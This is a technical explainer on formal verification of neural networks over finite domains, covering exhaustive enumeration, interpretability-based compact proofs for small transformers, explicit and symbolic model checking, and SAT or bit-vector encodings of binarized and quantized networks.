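| Domain | Number of inputs | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Rounded aircraft inputs | 860,672 | 0.9 seconds |
| One 32-bit number | 2^32, about 4.3 × 10⁹ | 72 minutes |
| Two 32-bit numbers | 2^64, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 585,000 years |
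| Ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 | about 10⁴⁷ | 3 × 10³³ years |
| Five 32-bit numbers, as in an aircraft network without rounding | 2^160, about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ | 5 × 10³⁴ years |
| A CIFAR-10 image with every colour value within 1/255 of the original | up to 3^3072, about 5 × 10¹⁴⁶⁵ | 2 × 10¹⁴⁵² years |

A network with a single 32-bit input is easy to check completely. Checking one with two such inputs would take a million cores about seven months, and no plausible improvement in hardware would make it possible to check one with five.

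The figure for the image comes from its 3,072 colour values, which are whole numbers from 0 to 255. Each can go down by one, stay the same or go up by one, except that a value at 0 or 255 has only two options. One core could finish within a day if only 22 values could change, and each additional value would triple the time. These estimates are also optimistic, because image classifiers and language models take much longer per run than a small aircraft network.

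Verifiers that reason about continuous regions can sometimes handle this image domain. α,β-CROWN's 123 proofs for vision transformers in the 2026 competition allowed changes of this size. Each proof covers all roughly 10¹⁴⁶⁵ images if the program uses the same arithmetic as the proof.

### Shorter proofs for small transformers

Knowing how a network works can also shorten a proof about a finite domain. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer a network's weights into an algorithm people can understand. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses this understanding to prove lower bounds on accuracy, the share of all possible inputs that a network answers correctly.

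"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" describes 151 small transformers trained to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The paper uses four numbers because that was the longest sequence for which every input could feasibly be run. There are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs. Running them all gives each model's exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92 per cent.

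The transformers have a single attention layer, and Gross and colleagues found that they all work in much the same way. Attention to a number grows with its size, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and the network then copies the number that receives the most attention. The team used this to write proofs that need far less computation:

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved, on average |
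|---|---|---|
| Enumeration | 2^47, about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2^25, about 34 million | 95.31% |
| Sub-cubic | 2^21, about 2 million | 70.2% |

The cubic proof checks only sequences with at most three different numbers (the largest, the last and one other). An attention layer computes a weighted average of contributions from its input numbers. Gross and colleagues show that the network is correct on a full sequence if it is correct on every such simpler sequence made from the same numbers, with the same largest and last number. The number of cases therefore grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, regardless of sequence length. The proof also assumes the least favourable order of the numbers, which loses some accuracy.

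To avoid checking every combination of three numbers, the sub-cubic proofs split the calculation into parts that depend on fewer numbers and take the worst case of each part separately. This can give a very poor bound when the parts share a variable. For example, if one part equals 10y and another equals −10y, where y is 0 or 1, their sum is always 0, but adding their separate minima gives 0 + (−10) = −10. Gross and colleagues reduce this loss by moving the average effect of the shared variable from one part to the other before taking the minima. Without this step, the proved accuracy falls from 70.2 to 34.9 per cent.

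When sequences are too long to check every input, a proof can still guarantee some accuracy, even if its bound is loose. A network that finds the largest of 20 numbers has 64²⁰, or about 10³⁶, possible inputs. Running them all would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, which Gross and colleagues estimate is roughly 2⁷⁰ times as many as training GPT-3 took. The cubic proof took less than two minutes and guaranteed an average accuracy of 88.4 per cent.

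Random sampling gives a closer estimate. The team's own sampling put the accuracy of these networks at about 99.5 per cent, and a million random inputs are enough to estimate any network's accuracy to within 0.2 percentage points with 99.9 per cent confidence. A proof of average accuracy is therefore worth the effort mainly if one needs certainty or wants to test an explanation of the network. The proof here also allows errors on up to 11.6 per cent of inputs, so it does not show that the network is right on every input.

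Later studies used the same idea to test explanations of other small networks. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) trained 100 networks to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. There are 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 possible inputs. Checking every input took 2.20 seconds and gave an average accuracy of 100 per cent.

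The shorter proof took 0.75 seconds. It builds an idealised network that follows the proposed explanation exactly and is so symmetrical that a single run determines its accuracy on every input. The proof then bounds the difference between the real network's scores and the idealised ones. If this bound is smaller than the idealised network's margin for the correct answer, the real network must also be correct.

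The average guarantee was 50.4 per cent, because the proof guaranteed close to 100 per cent accuracy for about half of the networks and 0 per cent for the rest. Enumeration had shown that the rest were accurate too, but many of them did not follow the explanation. Proofs based on an older explanation of the same kind of network gave a guarantee of 0 per cent every time. Wu and colleagues point out that this doesn't prove the older explanation wrong, because turning an informal explanation into a proof involves choices that may be too pessimistic.

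In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied transformers that add two numbers and output the remainder after division by 59, a task with only 59² = 3,481 possible inputs. They found that the network's layer of 512 ReLU neurons approximates an integral. Each neuron contributes the area of a rectangle under a curve, and the integral is largest for the correct answer.

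Their proof relies on the slope of this curve always staying between -2 and 2, much like the steepness argument for b(x). It can therefore bound the error of the approximation from the weights alone. In one network they examined closely, the bound on the relative error was between 0.48 and 0.70, depending on which of four frequencies the neurons used. Enumeration showed that the actual error was between 0.03 and 0.05. The bound was more than ten times too high because it ignores that errors in neighbouring rectangles partly cancel.

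A similar problem limits these proofs on larger networks. If a proof has to assume that the errors in every layer combine in the worst possible way, its bound soon becomes useless. For example, if each of ten layers could double an incoming error, an error of 0.01 could grow to about 10. In practice, many errors look like random noise and largely cancel out, but Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why.

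People also have to write each of these proofs by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) proposes automating this step with crosscoders, tools that describe the activity in many layers of a network using one shared set of features. It shows how to derive a proof from any crosscoder. On a 33-million-parameter language model that writes simple stories, the method gave meaningful bounds for individual layers, but the errors were too large to guarantee anything about the whole model.

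*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) instead proposes designing transformers to make proofs about them easier. Its method extracts a small part of a network and uses a solver to check whether that part makes the same decisions as a short symbolic program on every input in a stated domain. The work moved to building suitable networks after attempts to find such parts in ordinary trained ones failed. It does not aim to verify complete language models.

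## Model checking, and when it equals checking every input

A model checker starts with only a system's initial states and a rule for its moves, and follows those moves to find the other states, whereas enumeration works through a list of inputs that is complete before the check begins. *Model Checking*, the Turing Award lecture by Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis (2009), defines the problem as deciding whether a formula is true in a given state of a finite transition system. The formula is written in temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic.

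### Searching the reachable states

Explicit-state model checking generates the reachable states one by one and keeps them in memory. To check an invariant, the program proceeds as follows:

1. Put an initial state on a stack and add it to the set of visited states.
2. Look at the state on top of the stack. If it violates the condition, report the contents of the stack, from bottom to top, and stop.
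3. If a move leads from this state to one outside the visited set, put the new state on the stack, add it to the set and return to step 2.
4. Otherwise, remove the top state and continue with the one below it.
5. When the stack is empty, start again from an initial state outside the visited set. If there is none, the invariant holds.

The stack always holds a path from an initial state to the current one, so every violation comes with a run that leads to it. The visited set stops the search from going round a cycle forever, so the search must end if the system is finite.

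An old puzzle illustrates the search. A ferryman has to take a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a boat that holds him and one of them. He cannot leave the wolf alone with the goat, or the goat alone with the cabbage. *Principles of Model Checking* describes this as a system with 16 states, because each of the four is on one bank or the other. To solve the puzzle, one can remove the six forbidden states and use a model checker to test the invariant that the four are never all on the far bank. The invariant is false, and the counterexample is a solution with seven crossings: take the goat over, return alone, take the cabbage over, bring the goat back, take the wolf over, return alone, and take the goat over again.

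Engineers use the same search to find errors that depend on timing. In another example from the textbook, three programs share a number x that should stay between 0 and 200. The first adds 1 if x is below 200, the second subtracts 1 if x is above 0, and the third resets x to 0 if it equals 200. Each program looks correct, but x can become −1. This happens if x is 200, the second program checks that x is above 0, and the third resets x before the second subtracts. A tester sees this error only if the programs happen to run in that order, while a model checker tries every order.

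Such errors occur in practice. Model checking found five previously unknown errors in one module of the controller for NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft. An error identical to one of them got through testing and halted a flight experiment 96 million kilometres from Earth.

### Order and cycles

Some requirements depend on what happened earlier. A cash machine should pay out only after the customer has entered the correct PIN, but the state "paying out" does not by itself show whether that happened. The standard solution is to add a monitor, a small automaton that follows the run and records the relevant history. Here it needs one bit, for whether the customer has entered the correct PIN. Each state of the combined system consists of the machine's state and this bit, so the requirement becomes an invariant. The monitor at most doubles the number of states.

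Liveness properties need a search for cycles. Suppose that a system should eventually reach a goal. In a finite system, an infinite run must repeat some state, so if a run avoids the goal forever, the system has a cycle that avoids it too. The model checker therefore removes the goal states and looks for a cycle that it can reach from an initial state. The counterexample consists of a path to the cycle and one trip around it. (A state without moves gets a move to itself, so that a system that has stopped also counts as running forever.)

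Checking that a condition eventually holds forever is harder. This requirement fails exactly when some reachable state violates the condition and lies on a cycle. A checker could run a separate search from each violating state to see whether it leads back to itself, but with a million such states this might take a million searches of the whole system.

Nested depth-first search avoids this repetition. An outer search finds the violating states, and an inner search looks for a path from each one back to itself. All the inner searches share one visited set, so each state is visited at most twice in total. For this to work, an inner search may start from a state only after the outer search has finished exploring everything reachable from that state.

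For example, suppose state a leads to b, b and c lead to each other, and a and c violate the condition. If the inner search starts from a before c, it visits b and c and finds no way back to a. The later search from c stops at once because b is already in the visited set, so it misses the cycle between b and c. In the correct order, the search from c comes first and finds the cycle.

Linear temporal logic (LTL) covers all these requirements. An LTL formula describes a single run, and a system satisfies the formula if every run does. The model checker translates the formula's negation into an automaton that accepts exactly the runs that violate the formula, and combines this automaton with the system. A violating run exists if the combined system has a reachable cycle through an accepting state. Barnat, Bloemen and colleagues call this the textbook approach, and describe ways to divide the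 search for cycles among several processors.

Computation tree logic (CTL) can also require that a certain kind of run exists. For example, it can require that from every reachable state, some run leads back to the start, which means that an operator can always restart the system. Clarke and colleagues point out that no LTL formula expresses this.

Two drinks machines show how LTL and CTL differ. The first chooses between soda and beer when it delivers the drink, and the second chooses when it takes the coin. Both produce the same sequences of coins and drinks, so no LTL formula about these events can distinguish them. A CTL formula can, because it can express that beer is always still possible after the customer has paid, which is true only of the first machine.

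To check a CTL formula, the model checker finds the set of states where each part of the formula is true, starting with the smallest parts. For "some run reaches p", it starts with the states where p is true, then keeps adding states that have a move into the set until there are none left to add.

### What the search costs

Let N be the number of reachable states, M the number of moves between them, and c the length of the formula. The table gives the standard worst-case bounds, ignoring constant factors. The last column applies them to a system with a million states, four million moves and a formula of length 10.

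| Property | Cost | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant | N·(1 + c) + M | 15 million steps |
| CTL formula | (N + M)·c | 50 million steps |
| LTL formula | (N + M)·2^c | 5 billion steps |

All three costs grow in proportion to the size of the system. The first CTL algorithm, from the early 1980s, needed time proportional to the square of that size. The cost of LTL is exponential because the number of states in the automaton can grow exponentially with the length of the formula. Clarke and colleagues regard this as tolerable because formulas are usually short. A much better algorithm is unlikely, since LTL model checking is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

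The search for an invariant violation also has to store up to N states. It does not have to store the moves, because a program can compute them from the system's description as needed.

### State explosion

A short description can define an enormous number of states. *Principles of Model Checking* gives the example of a program with ten locations (points its execution can be at), three true-or-false variables and five whole-number variables that range from 0 to 9. It has up to 10 × 2³ × 10⁵ = 8 million states, which a model checker can handle. Adding an array of 50 bits multiplies this by 2⁵⁰, to about 9 × 10²¹. Storing one bit per state would take about a billion terabytes.

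The same growth occurs when several components run in parallel. If each of n components has m states, the whole system can have mⁿ states. The alternating bit protocol, a simple method for resending lost messages, consists of a sender with eight locations, a receiver with six and a timer with two. With two channels that each hold up to ten messages, it has about 10¹¹ states.

The number of input combinations for the aircraft controller grows quickly with each added variable. Jia and Rinard's table has 860,672 combinations of five inputs. Including seven values for the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation and five for the previous advisory brings the total to about 30 million. A second intruder would add its own distance, angle, heading, speed and time, raising the number to about 4.5 × 10¹³.

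In 2008, Baier and Katoen put the limit of explicit-state model checkers at 10⁸ to 10⁹ states. Clarke and colleagues considered the basic method adequate for about a million. Computers have more memory now, but each doubling makes room for only one more bit of state. At 20 bytes per state, a terabyte holds 50 billion states, about as many as 35 or 36 bits can describe.

Partial order reduction cuts the number of states a model checker visits by ignoring the order of events that do not affect each other. If ten components each perform one independent action, they can do so in 3,628,800 orders and pass through 1,024 states. All the orders end in the same state, so if the property does not depend on the intermediate states, the checker can follow a single order, which has 11 states. The technique helps most with software whose parts run independently. Symbolic methods, which represent whole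 sets of states by formulas, can handle far larger systems in favourable cases. But no method avoids state explosion on every system unless P equals PSPACE, which most researchers doubt.

### The equivalence

For a network that handles each input separately, checking every input is a special case of model checking. Let D be a finite set of inputs and f a deterministic function without memory. Define a transition system as follows:

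- The states are the members of D, and all of them are initial.
- The only move from each state x leads back to x.
- State x has the label "ok" if P(x) implies R(f(x)), and no label otherwise.

The claim is that this system satisfies "always ok" exactly when enumeration finds no counterexample.

This holds because the only run from x repeats x forever. If enumeration finds no counterexample, every x in D has the label "ok", so every state on every run has it. Conversely, if x is a counterexample, it is an initial state without the label, so the run from x violates "always ok" at its first state.

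The two methods also need the same number of network evaluations. Each has to run the network once to label an input x, so if the property holds, both need |D| evaluations, where |D| is the number of inputs. (Either can skip the inputs for which P is false.) If the property fails, both can stop at the first violation and report the same x. A general-purpose model checker would also store |D| visited states, which is unnecessary here because no state leads to another.

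Jia and Rinard call the points of their grid "states". The term is accurate because their check of the rounded aircraft network is a model-checking run with 860,672 initial states, each with a transition to itself.

The move from x to itself matters because temporal logic usually applies only to infinite runs. Tripakis (2019), in *Verification, Reachability*, warns that a system that stops whenever it violates a condition formally satisfies "always" that condition, because no infinite run contains a violation. Without the moves from each x to itself, the system built from D would have no infinite runs, so "always ok" would be true for every network.

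The proof uses five assumptions about the network and its property:

- D is finite.
- Every member of D can occur as an input.
- The network has no memory, so its output depends only on the current input.
- The network is deterministic, so the same input always gives the same output.
- The property concerns one input and its output at a time.

Both methods also assume that the f they evaluate is the function the deployed program computes. If it is not, both give the same answer about the wrong function.

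### Four positions in a corridor

In the following example, some inputs never occur. A robot starts at position 0 in a corridor with positions 0, 1, 2 and 3, and its goal is position 2. At each step, the network receives the robot's position and chooses a move, which is legal if the robot stays in the corridor.

| Position | Move | Legal | Reachable from 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | right, to 1 | yes | yes |
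| 1 | left, to 0 | yes | yes |
| 2 | stay | yes | no |
| 3 | right, out of the corridor | no | no |

Checking all four positions finds a violation at position 3. A model checker that starts at position 0 reaches only positions 0 and 1, so it proves that every move the robot makes is legal. It also finds the cycle from 0 to 1 and back, which disproves the claim that the robot eventually reaches its goal.

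Checking whether each move is legal cannot reveal this second failure. If the network moved right at position 1, the robot would reach the goal in two steps, but the column of legal and illegal moves would be the same. A stricter rule, such as requiring every move to bring the robot closer to position 2, can reveal the failure because the move from 1 to 0 breaks it. If every move from a reachable position obeyed this rule until the robot arrived, the distance to the goal would keep falling, so the robot would have to get there. But somebody has to find a suitable measure of progress, and a network that makes a sensible detour would fail the check.

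Whether the illegal move at 3 matters depends on how much one trusts the model. The proof that the robot never reaches 3 assumes that it starts at 0 and that its moves always work. If someone might place the robot at 3, or a faulty sensor might report that position, the violation found by enumeration is a real problem.

If every input in D passes the check, then every run whose inputs all come from D consists of legal moves, whatever the environment does. An engineer who can enumerate D can therefore prove this kind of safety property without modelling the environment. They need a model of the environment when enumeration finds violations that may be unreachable, or when the property concerns more than a single step.

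### Networks with memory

Suppose the robot's network has one bit of memory, which records whether the robot has already been at position 1. On its first visit there, the robot moves left and sets the bit, and on its second it moves right. The robot now visits 0, 1, 0, 1, 2, so it reaches the goal.

Enumerating positions no longer works, because the network gives two different answers at position 1. Treating the position and the bit together as the input fixes this and gives eight combinations. The model checker uses these combinations as its states and finds that five are reachable.

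A model checker can cover input sequences of every length by examining each memory state with each possible input. A network with 20 bits of memory has about a million memory states, so with four possible inputs at each step, there are about four million combinations of memory state and input. A model checker can examine these in seconds. Testing every sequence directly is infeasible, since there are 4⁵⁰, or about 10³⁰, sequences of length 50 alone.

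The saving is so large because many sequences leave the network in the same memory state and so have the same possible futures. The search records visited states, so it examines those futures only once. When different histories never lead to the same state, recording visited states saves nothing. This happens with a language model if its state is the whole text so far. Different texts remain different however they continue, so there are as many states as texts. Recurrent networks have a milder version of this problem. A memory of ten 32-bit numbers allows 2³²⁰ states, although many may be unreachable.

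### Chance and choice

Suppose the floor at position 0 is slippery, so a move to the right may end at 1 or slide to 2. The original network without memory is unchanged, so enumerating its inputs gives the same result, but the transition system now has two transitions from 0. A model checker still rejects the claim that the robot eventually reaches 2, because the robot might never slide.

If this answer seems too pessimistic, one can add a fairness assumption that if the robot is at 0 infinitely often, it slides infinitely often. Every run that satisfies the assumption reaches the goal. With k such assumptions, the time needed to check a CTL formula rises by a factor of at most about k. The proof then depends on the assumption, which somebody has to justify from knowledge of the floor.

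If a network is not deterministic, running it once on each input shows only one of the possible outputs for that input. Some programs choose their output at random, and some graphics processors add numbers in a varying order, which can slightly change the result. To restore the equivalence with model checking, enumeration has to list every possible output y for each input x and treat each pair (x, y) as a state. This is easy if a program draws from a short list of outputs, but much harder if the variation comes from the hardware.

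Ordinary model checking says whether a violation can happen, not how likely it is. If the robot slides to the goal with probability 0.1 at each attempt, the probability p of ever reaching the goal from 0 satisfies

p = 0.1 + 0.9·p,

because a robot that does not slide goes to 1 and returns to 0. The solution is p = 1, although one possible run never reaches the goal. After 100 attempts, the probability that the robot has still not arrived is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003. Probabilistic model checkers solve equations of this kind for all states together. For a network without memory, one can instead extend enumeration by adding up the probabilities of the inputs that violate the property.

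### Properties that compare two inputs

Global robustness requires similar inputs to give similar outputs. For the robot, this could mean that the network must choose the same move at positions 0 and 1. No rule that checks each position separately can express this requirement. A network that always moves left and one that always moves right both meet it, so the rule would have to accept "right at 0" and "left at 1". The robot's network makes exactly those two moves, so it would pass despite violating the requirement.

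The same argument applies to LTL, which evaluates each run separately. Requirements that compare several runs are called hyperproperties. The usual way to verify them is to check two copies of the system side by side, as Katz and colleagues did for continuous inputs, so that each state is a pair of inputs.

Jia and Rinard's grid has about 370 billion pairs of points. If robustness only concerns points that differ by at most one grid step in each input, each point has at most 242 neighbours, which leaves about 100 million pairs. The network needs to run only once per grid point, because a program can store the outputs and compare them. For a small network, the comparisons may take longer than the evaluations. Checking robustness around one fixed input does not require pairs, because that input's output is known and each check involves only one other input.

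### Infinitely many inputs

If the robot's position can be any real number, the continuous methods described earlier can still determine whether a property holds for a single step. To check whole runs, we can group the positions into finitely many cells and allow a move from one cell to another if at least one position in the first can lead to a position in the second.

Clarke and colleagues explain that if a property required of all runs holds in this simplified system, it also holds in the original. The property may fail in the simplified system but hold in the original, because the simplified system can combine moves from different positions in the same cell into a run that the original does not have. The model checker therefore has to check any counterexample against the original system and, if the original system has no such run, divide the cells more finely.

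### When a bounded search becomes a proof

A bounded search examines only runs of up to k moves. If it finds no violation, there may still be one after k + 1 moves, so in general the search is a thorough test, not a proof. But for a finite system, there is always some k for which finding no violation within k moves proves that none exists. The smallest such k is the completeness threshold.

For an invariant, the threshold is at most the greatest distance from the initial states to any reachable state, where distance is the fewest moves needed. A search of that many moves visits every reachable state. In the original corridor, the only other reachable position is one move from the start, so a search of one move proves that the robot never reaches 3. In the system built from D, every state is initial, so the threshold is zero. Enumeration is a bounded search of zero moves, so it is a full proof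 for a network without memory.

The threshold can also be very large. A 50-bit counter that starts at 0 and adds 1 at each step needs about 10¹⁵ steps to reach its last value. If the error occurs only at that value, searching a million steps covers about a billionth of those needed to find it.

An explicit search that works outwards from the initial states, one step at a time, can detect when it has reached the threshold because the next step adds no new states. A bounded search that represents runs by formulas doesn't keep a list of the states it has reached, and computing the threshold from the system's description can be very hard. Bounded searches are still excellent at finding errors. Clarke and colleagues mention a circuit with 9,510 one-bit memory cells, in which a bounded search took 69 seconds to find an error 37 steps from the start.

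Clarke and colleagues use the diameter, the greatest distance between any two states, as the bound for both invariants and "eventually reaches the goal", but it can be too small for the second. Suppose state a leads to b, b to c, c to d, and d to itself, and a goal state has moves to and from all four. The diameter is 2, because any state can reach any other within two moves by going through the goal. But a run from a that avoids the goal needs four moves before it repeats a state. The number of states is a safe bound, because a run with that many moves must visit some state twice, and if it has avoided the goal until then, it can repeat that loop forever without reaching the goal.

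### Is all finite-state model checking enumeration?

Explicit-state model checkers enumerate states and moves, which partly supports the claim sometimes made that all model checking of finite systems is just enumeration. The program visits every reachable state, and Baier and Katoen describe the method as exploring the states by brute force. A graph algorithm then uses the result, for example to find a cycle.

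The claim is false if it means that checking each input and output is enough. The robot's network has the same four input-output pairs wherever the robot starts. If the robot starts at 0, its moves are always legal but it never reaches the goal. If it starts at 2, its moves are legal and it is already at the goal. If it starts at 3, its first move is illegal. The pairs alone therefore can't determine whether the robot's moves are legal or whether it reaches the goal.

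A model checker searches a finite graph rather than enumerating runs. A system that can choose between two moves at every step has infinitely many infinite runs, even if it has only two states. The search can still give an answer about all of them, because if a finite system violates an LTL formula, the graph always contains a finite path to a bad state or a bad cycle.

The two methods work well together when a network with few possible inputs controls a finite system. A program can run the network once on every input and store the chosen actions in a table. The model checker then looks up each action during its search, so the network does not have to run again, even when many states share an input.

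## Deciding a finite domain without visiting every input

A verifier can settle many inputs at once by describing them with a formula. Suppose a device has 40 switches and sounds an alarm when at least three are on. The verifier must prove that the alarm sounds whenever the first three switches are on. The other 37 switches have 2³⁷ possible settings, about 137 billion, and trying them all at a million per second would take 38 hours. The verifier can instead reason that if the alarm is silent, at most two switches are on, which contradicts the assumption that the first three are on. This proof doesn't depend on the other 37 switches, so it covers all of their settings.

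Symbolic methods automate the search for such arguments. They encode inputs and states as bits and use a formula over those bits to represent the set of all assignments that make it true. Most sets have no short formula, because n bits allow 2^(2^n) different sets and there are far fewer short formulas. These methods therefore work well only on problems with some structure.

### Binary decision diagrams

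A binary decision diagram is a flowchart that evaluates a formula by testing one bit at a time, always in the same order. Each test has a branch for 0 and one for 1, and every path ends in "true" or "false". To keep the chart small, a program merges identical parts and removes any test whose two branches lead to the same place.

The diagram for the alarm only has to track how many of the switches tested so far are on, so it needs 114 tests to cover the roughly 10¹² settings of 40 switches. For a given order of the bits, each formula has exactly one reduced diagram, so a program can check whether two formulas are equivalent by comparing their diagrams.

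A model checker can store a set of states as one diagram and the allowed moves as another. It then finds the reachable states as follows:

1. Start with the diagram for the initial states.
2. Combine it with the diagram for the moves, which gives a diagram for all states one move away.
3. Add these states to the set.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the set stops changing.

The result is a fixed point, meaning that another move adds nothing. An invariant holds if this set contains no state that violates it.

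For example, suppose 50 lamps are all off at the start and each move switches one lamp on or off. After k rounds, the set contains every state with at most k lamps on. After 50 rounds it contains all 2⁵⁰ states, about 10¹⁵, and the diagram for the set never needs more than 650 tests. The 50-bit counter described earlier has as many states, but each round adds only one, so the computation would still take about 10¹⁵ rounds.

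Liveness properties also reduce to fixed points. To find the states from which a run can avoid a goal forever, the program starts with all states outside the goal and repeatedly removes any state that has no move to itself or to another state still in the set.

### Why multiplication defeats diagrams

The size of a diagram can depend heavily on the order of the tests. For the formula "(x1 and y1) or (x2 and y2) or … or (x20 and y20)", the diagram needs 40 tests if each x comes just before its partner y, but 2,097,150 if all the x's come first, because it then has to distinguish every combination of x values.

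For multiplication, no variable order keeps the diagram small. The middle bit of the product of two n-bit numbers x and y is bit n − 1, counting from 0 at the right. If y is 2^j, multiplying by y shifts x left by j places, so the middle bit equals bit n − 1 − j of x. Different values of y therefore pick out different bits of x. A diagram that tests all of x first needs a separate continuation for nearly every value of x, about 65,000 for 16-bit numbers and 4.3 billion for 32-bit ones. Randal Bryant, who developed reduced diagrams in the 1980s, proved that the diagram for the middle bit grows exponentially with n under every order.

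Multiplication is easier in a trained network, because the weights are fixed. Computing 6x, for instance, only requires adding two shifted copies of x, 4x and 2x. Summing the products is harder. A diagram for one neuron can track a running total, as the alarm's diagram tracks a count, but a layer of 64 neurons computes 64 different totals from the same inputs, and a diagram for the whole network may have to distinguish all their combinations.

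*QVIP* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), a paper on verifying quantized networks, concludes that diagrams can hardly be extended beyond networks with one-bit values. For one-bit networks, diagrams have the advantage that a program can use the finished diagram to count all the counterexamples as well as find one.

### Bounded model checking as one formula

A SAT solver decides whether some assignment makes a Boolean formula true. It fixes a few bits and works out the consequences. When it reaches a contradiction, it backtracks and adds a clause that rules out the combination of values responsible. If that combination involves three bits, the clause rules out an eighth of all assignments.

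In a bounded search, the solver receives a formula that describes every run of k moves. Let s0, s1, …, sk be k + 1 copies of the state. I(s) means that s is an initial state, T(s, s′) that a move leads from s to s′, and Bad(s) that s violates the invariant. The unrolled formula is

I(s0) and T(s0, s1) and … and T(sk−1, sk) and (Bad(s0) or … or Bad(sk)).

An assignment that satisfies the formula for a bound k gives a run of at most k steps that reaches a bad state. Suppose a three-bit counter starts at 0 and adds 2 at each step, returning to 0 after 6. If 6 is the bad state, the formula has no solution for k = 2, but for k = 3 the solver finds the run 0, 2, 4, 6. If 7 is the bad state, the formula has no solution for any k, but each query covers only runs of up to k steps.

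The formula grows only in proportion to k, so bounded searches can handle systems whose diagrams would be too large.

A network without memory needs no moves, so the formula is just

P(x) and y = f(x) and not R(y).

A single query of this kind proves or refutes the property for the whole finite domain.

### Proofs for runs of any length

Induction can prove an invariant for runs of every length. The proof must show that the initial states are safe and that every move from a safe state leads to another safe state. For the three-bit counter, the invariant "s is never 7" is true, but this proof fails because 5 is safe and adding 2 to it gives 7. The induction step covers every safe state, including those, like 5, that the counter never reaches.

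A method called k-induction assumes k safe states in a row instead of one. The solver checks that the first k states of every run are safe, and that k consecutive safe states never lead to an unsafe one. The only way to reach 7 is through 1, 3 and 5, and the only way to reach 1 is from 7. Four consecutive safe states therefore never lead to 7, so the proof succeeds with k = 4.

This can require an enormous k. For a 50-bit counter that adds 2, with the largest number as the bad state, k must be 2⁴⁹, or about 5.6 × 10¹⁴. If unreachable safe states form a loop with an exit to a bad state, no k works unless the formula also requires the k states to be different.

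IC3, which Aaron Bradley published in 2011, searches for a stronger invariant that ordinary induction can prove. It maintains a series of formulas, each covering every state reachable within a certain number of moves. When IC3 finds a state that leads to a violation, it checks whether any state covered by the previous formula can move to it. If not, IC3 excludes the state it found and tries to exclude similar ones.

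In the example, IC3 finds that 5, which is 101 in binary, leads to 7. No initial state leads to 101. IC3 then drops bits from the description and finds that it can exclude every number that ends in 1, because adding 2 to an even number gives another even number. The condition "the last bit is 0" is an invariant that rules out 7, and the same proof works for 50 bits.

Each of these queries involves a single move, so the formulas don't grow with the length of the run. IC3 stops with a proof when two successive formulas in its series describe the same states. It can still take exponentially long if the invariant has no short description.

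### A binarized neuron as a count

A binarized network is a quantized network in which the weights and the values passed between layers are either −1 or 1. For example, a neuron with five inputs and weights 1, 1, −1, 1 and −1 outputs 1 if the weighted sum is at least 0 and −1 otherwise. Each term of the sum is 1 if the input equals its weight and −1 if it does not. If k inputs equal their weights, the sum is 2k − 5, so the neuron outputs 1 exactly when k is at least 3.

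If we write 0 in place of −1 for the inputs and the output, the neuron becomes

y = 1 exactly when x1 + x2 + (1 − x3) + x4 + (1 − x5) ≥ 3.

The multiplications have disappeared, and what remains is the same kind of count as in the alarm.

*Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2017) translates networks of this kind into Boolean formulas for a standard SAT solver. The solver needs the count written as clauses. If y = 1, at least one of any three agreements must hold, which gives ten clauses. If y = 0, at least one of any three must fail, which gives ten more.

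Listing clauses this way soon becomes impossible. A neuron with 100 inputs and a threshold of 50 would need about 10²⁹ clauses for each direction. One can instead add a new bit for each statement "at least j of the first i inputs agree". This statement is true if j of the first i − 1 agree, or if j − 1 of them agree and input i does too. About 5,000 extra bits are enough for this neuron.

Jia and Rinard's *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (2020) avoids the translation by using a solver, MiniSatCS, that works directly with the count. In the five-input example, the solver can set y to 1 as soon as three inputs agree. If y is already set to 1 and two inputs disagree, it can infer that the other three agree. Verification is also faster for networks with fewer non-zero weights, because each neuron counts fewer inputs.

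This speed makes the answer harder to check. Standard SAT solvers can output a proof that a formula has no solution, which a small separate program can check. *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the standard proof format does not support MiniSatCS's counting constraint, so anyone who relies on a "no counterexample" answer from MiniSatCS has to trust the solver. The paper rewrites the constraint in an equivalent form that translates into clauses, or into the linear inequalities over bits that some other solvers accept.

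### A quantized neuron as a bit-vector formula

In practice, most quantized networks use more bits than binarized ones. Tesla, for example, designed one of its Autopilot chips to run 8-bit networks. In *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020) describe how a neuron in a quantized network computes a weighted sum of integers, rounds the result to fewer bits, and replaces any value outside the permitted range with the nearest limit. The last step is called saturation.

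A neuron from a small network in Zhang and colleagues' paper shows how this works. It has two inputs between 0 and 63 and computes

s = 9·x1 − 20·x2

t = s/16, rounded down

y = max(0, min(63, t)).

Zhang and colleagues round to the nearest integer, while the formula here follows Henzinger and colleagues and rounds down. The two rules can give different outputs. For x1 = 11 and x2 = 2, s/16 is 59/16, or about 3.7, so y is 3 when rounded down and 4 when rounded to the nearest integer.

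A bit-vector solver handles addition, shifts and comparisons on fixed-length rows of bits. Here s lies between −1,260 and 567, so it needs 12 bits. Dividing by 16 and rounding down drops the last four bits. The solver replaces each operation with a Boolean circuit that performs it and passes the resulting formula to a SAT solver. The formula includes every rounding step, so the answer applies to the integer program itself.

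The methods for continuous inputs lose much of their advantage here because a quantized neuron still rounds when it is fixed as active, which makes it a step function with many small steps rather than a linear function.

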